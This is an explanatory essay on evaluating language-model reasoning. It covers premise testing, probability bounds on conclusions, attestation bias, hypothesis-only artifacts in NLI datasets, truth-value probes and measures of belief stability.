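Suppose a model outputs the statement "Mercury does not conduct electricity". The correct answer follows from the premises that mercury is a metal and that all metals conduct electricity. The model may lack one of these premises, fail to combine them, or make a valid inference from a false premise such as "Liquids cannot conduct electricity". Testing each premise with a separate question helps to distinguish these causes.

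| Question | Missing knowledge | Failed inference | False premise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is mercury a metal? | Not sure | Yes | Yes |
| Do all metals conduct electricity? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All dravs conduct electricity, and selk is a drav. Must selk conduct electricity? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can any liquid conduct electricity? | Yes | Yes | No |

The third question uses invented words so that the model can't answer from memory. If the model gets all four right, it has the necessary pieces but did not combine them. The tester can then repeat the original question with both premises in the prompt. If the model then answers correctly, it probably failed to recall the premises when it needed them.

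The test itself may also rely on a false premise. A test that treated "All metals are solid at room temperature" as true would penalise a model for correctly saying that mercury is liquid at that temperature.

### Why doubt accumulates

So far, the premises have been simply true or false, but a model may be only 90% sure of each one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the relevant theorem: in a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion (1 minus its probability) is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. For three premises with a probability of 0.9 each:

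P(conclusion) ≥ 1 − (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.7

An example with ten equally likely situations shows how the probability can fall this low. The first premise is false only in situation 1, the second only in situation 2 and the third only in situation 3. Each premise has a probability of 0.9, but all three are true in only seven situations. If the conclusion is false in the other three, its probability is 0.7.

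If the premises are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The conclusion is at least this probable, and it may be more probable because it could be true even if a premise is false.

| Premises, each at 0.9 | Guaranteed minimum for the conclusion | All premises true, if independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.729 |
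| 4 | 0.6 | 0.656 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.349 |

The average tree in EntailmentBank has about four starting premises. A calibrated model, one whose confidence matches how often it is right, could therefore assign a probability of 90% to each premise and only 66% to the conclusion. If a tester treats any probability above 80% as belief, the model counts as believing every premise but not the conclusion. Marking it as inconsistent would penalise it for handling uncertainty correctly.

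Richardson and colleagues' scoring can fail a model whose probabilities are coherent. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of two independent premises and 0.81 to their conclusion. These probabilities are coherent, but the score is 1 − 0.81 × 0.19 = 0.846, which is below the chance level of 0.875, so the model fails the item.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes two paradoxes that illustrate the general problem. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing, so a person might reasonably believe that any given ticket will lose. But the claim that all the tickets will lose is certainly false. In the preface paradox, an author believes every statement in their book but also believes, from experience, that the book contains a mistake. Henry Kyburg, who devised the lottery paradox, concluded that believing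 each of several claims does not commit a person to believing that they are all true. Critics reply that if inconsistent beliefs are acceptable, it is hard to explain why anyone should change their mind because of a paradox.

A tester can avoid deciding which statement is wrong by collecting the model's probability for each one and counting an error only when the conclusion's probability falls below a minimum set by the premises. That minimum is 1 minus the sum of the premises' probabilities of being false. Premises that the conclusion doesn't need should be left out of the sum because they lower the minimum. Tests with a single premise are the strictest, since the conclusion must be at least as probable as that premise. With ten premises at 0.9 each, the minimum is 0, so no answer could count as an error.

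### Judging entailment from memory

A model may label a premise as entailing a conclusion only because it would label the conclusion true without the premise. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, call this attestation bias, because the model's training text probably attested the conclusion. To measure it, they first had each model label the conclusion by itself as true, false or unknown. They then replaced the premise with one that should not entail the conclusion. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not.

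LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to classify a replacement premise as entailing its conclusion if they had labelled the conclusion true. A manual check found that 9.6% of the replacement premises did entail their conclusions, so some of these supposed errors were correct answers.

McKenna and colleagues also used entity swaps to make the conclusions unfamiliar. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference is still valid if Helsinki replaces India and Granny Smith apples replace rice. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the entailments with the original names, 66.5% when rare names replaced them and 55.3% when common names did. Swaps are a useful control for an entailment test because they can make both sentences false without changing whether one entails the other.

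Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, used the same idea to retrain models. An entailment graph records which verb phrases entail others. For example, "was assassinated in" entails "died in". A program extracted these relations from news articles and filled them with random names, producing pairs such as "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London", which entails "Steve Jobs died in London". Both statements are false, so a model has to learn the inference instead of recalling the fact. The training set had 5,500 valid pairs and 5,500 invalid ones.

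The next table shows bias when the premises are replaced, measured as how many percentage points more often a model answers "entailed" for conclusions it labels true than for other conclusions. The last two columns show how well the model separates valid from invalid inferences after names are swapped for common ones, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (higher is better).

| Model | Bias | With step-by-step prompts | After retraining | Inference score | After retraining |
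| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 26.0 | 15.1 | 7.6 | 61.0 | 68.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.0 | 22.6 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 6.0 | 59.1 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.2 | 16.0 | 8.3 | 69.6 | 76.7 |

The inference scores matter because a model could remove all its bias by never answering "entailed". Retraining reduced bias and raised the inference scores. Step-by-step prompts reduced bias less and lowered the scores by 2 to 4 points.

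Retraining changed scores on SNLI by less than a point in either direction. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen SNLI during their original training. Another possible reason is that SNLI's captions describe unnamed people in photos, so a model has few known facts to use. The researchers also acknowledge that the benefit may not extend beyond inference tasks.

### Guessing the label from one sentence

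*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes attestation bias, which comes from a model's original training, from clues that dataset builders leave in their sentences. Both let a model answer without using the premise, but swapping names does not remove clues in the wording.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-based classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. It chose the correct label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI, while always choosing the most common label would score about 35%. The classifier evidently picked up on workers' writing habits. To write an entailed sentence, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". To write a contradiction, they used "nobody" or said that someone was sleeping, which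 conflicts with almost any activity. The word "cat" was also associated with contradictions, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into items that this classifier got right (easy) and items it got wrong (hard). DIIN, one of the best NLI models at the time, scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI but 72.7% on the hard part. Balancing each clue across the labels is safer than deleting the easy items, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a sign that the label is *not* contradiction.

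Sentences written by language models can contain stronger clues to the label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* compared a BERT classifier's accuracy on SNLI's second sentences with its accuracy on model-written ones.

| Writer | Label guessed from the second sentence | Labels that the researchers agreed with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People (SNLI) | 72% | 92.7% |
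| Mistral-7B | 86% | 83.7% |
| Llama-2-70B | 91% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 94.3% |

GPT-4's examples had the most accurate labels, but they also contained the most obvious clues to those labels. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. The phrase usually does contradict the caption, so checking the labels by hand would not have revealed that repeating it makes them easy to guess.

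Attempts to fix the problem have had mixed results. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote sentences to fool existing models, and classifiers that saw only the second sentence did poorly. But in two of its three rounds, the model RoBERTa did little better with both sentences, so the items may have been too hard for it. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) still found a 23-point gap between RoBERTa's accuracy on easy and hard SNLI items when the premises were uninformative. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gave less weight to training items with strong clues. This slightly reduced the model's agreement with a classifier that saw only the second sentence, from 49.9% to 45.0%.

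A newer dataset about Southeast Asian culture, *SEA-NLI* (2026), looks better. Two language models had F1 scores of 21% to 29% without the premise, below the 33% expected from guessing, and 77% to 88% with it. However, these seem to be general-purpose models that had not trained on the dataset's second sentences, so they could not have learned its particular clues. The low scores could also mean that the models sensibly answered "neutral" because they had no premise. Training a classifier on the second sentences, as Gururangan and colleagues did, would be a stronger check.

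### Truth judgements inside a model

Researchers can also look for truth judgements in a model's internal activity rather than its answers. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) trained probes to estimate whether a model represents a sentence as true, then changed the text before the sentence. They used SNLI and EntailmentBank, with Llama 2 and OLMo models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

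In one EntailmentBank item, the premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there. They support "December" as the answer to when New York has its shortest days and count against "June". The table gives average results for one of the more accurate probes on Llama-2-7B.

| Text before the answer | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Premises described as correct | 0.92 | 0.10 |
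| Premises described as incorrect | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| No premises (average for both answers) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The model clearly used the premises, but irrelevant text also affected the probe. On average, unrelated premises moved the probe's estimate 0.58 times as far as the real ones, and strings of random characters moved it 0.52 times as far. For a similar probe trained on sentences without premises, the figures were 0.90 and 1.04, so random characters had about as much effect as the real premises.

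The correct response is less clear when the text calls a true premise incorrect. A model that relies on the text should become less confident in the right answer, while one that relies on what it learned in training should ignore the description. Schouten and colleagues therefore scored departures from each of these behaviours separately. The instruction-tuned version of OLMo tended to rely on the text more than the base version did.

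They also shifted Llama-2-13B's internal representation of the premises towards "false". This lowered the probe's estimate for conclusions that followed from the premises, by up to about ten percentage points, and raised it for conclusions that conflicted with them. The direction the probe found therefore seems to play a part in the inference. However, a probe may pick up what people commonly believe instead of what the model treats as true.

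SNLI's label clues appeared here as well. One probe reached 63% accuracy on SNLI while barely responding to the premises. Schouten and colleagues suggest adding a probe for the relation between premise and conclusion, so researchers can separately measure belief in the premise, belief in the conclusion and the inference.

### How stable a belief is

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested whether a model's belief holds alongside other statements that the model does not reject. A model may seem equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but its belief about Oslo is more fragile if it also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible.

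For each statement P that the model believes, a probe estimates the probability of P from sentences of the form "Given x, P", where x is another statement that the model believes or is unsure about. The stability of P is the share of these statements x for which the estimated probability stays above the model's threshold for belief. If it stays above the threshold for 176 of 200 statements, the stability of P is 0.88.

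Dies and colleagues tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A belief's own probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability. At most 0.21% of the pairs of statements had probabilities that passed every coherence test, but the typical adjustment needed to make a pair coherent was only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points per probability. An all-or-nothing test would not have distinguished slight incoherence from serious incoherence.

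The researchers then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged the model three times about each one. The less stable beliefs changed more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The evidence for individual combinations is weaker, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in 11 combinations, entirely below zero in one, and included zero in the other 24.

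Most statements about one city's location have no bearing on another's, so a high stability score may largely mean that irrelevant text doesn't affect the model. That is desirable, and Schouten and colleagues' probes often failed a similar test, but it doesn't show that the model responds correctly to relevant evidence. A model that always gave 1963 as the year Everest was first climbed, regardless of context, would be very stable even though the date is wrong.
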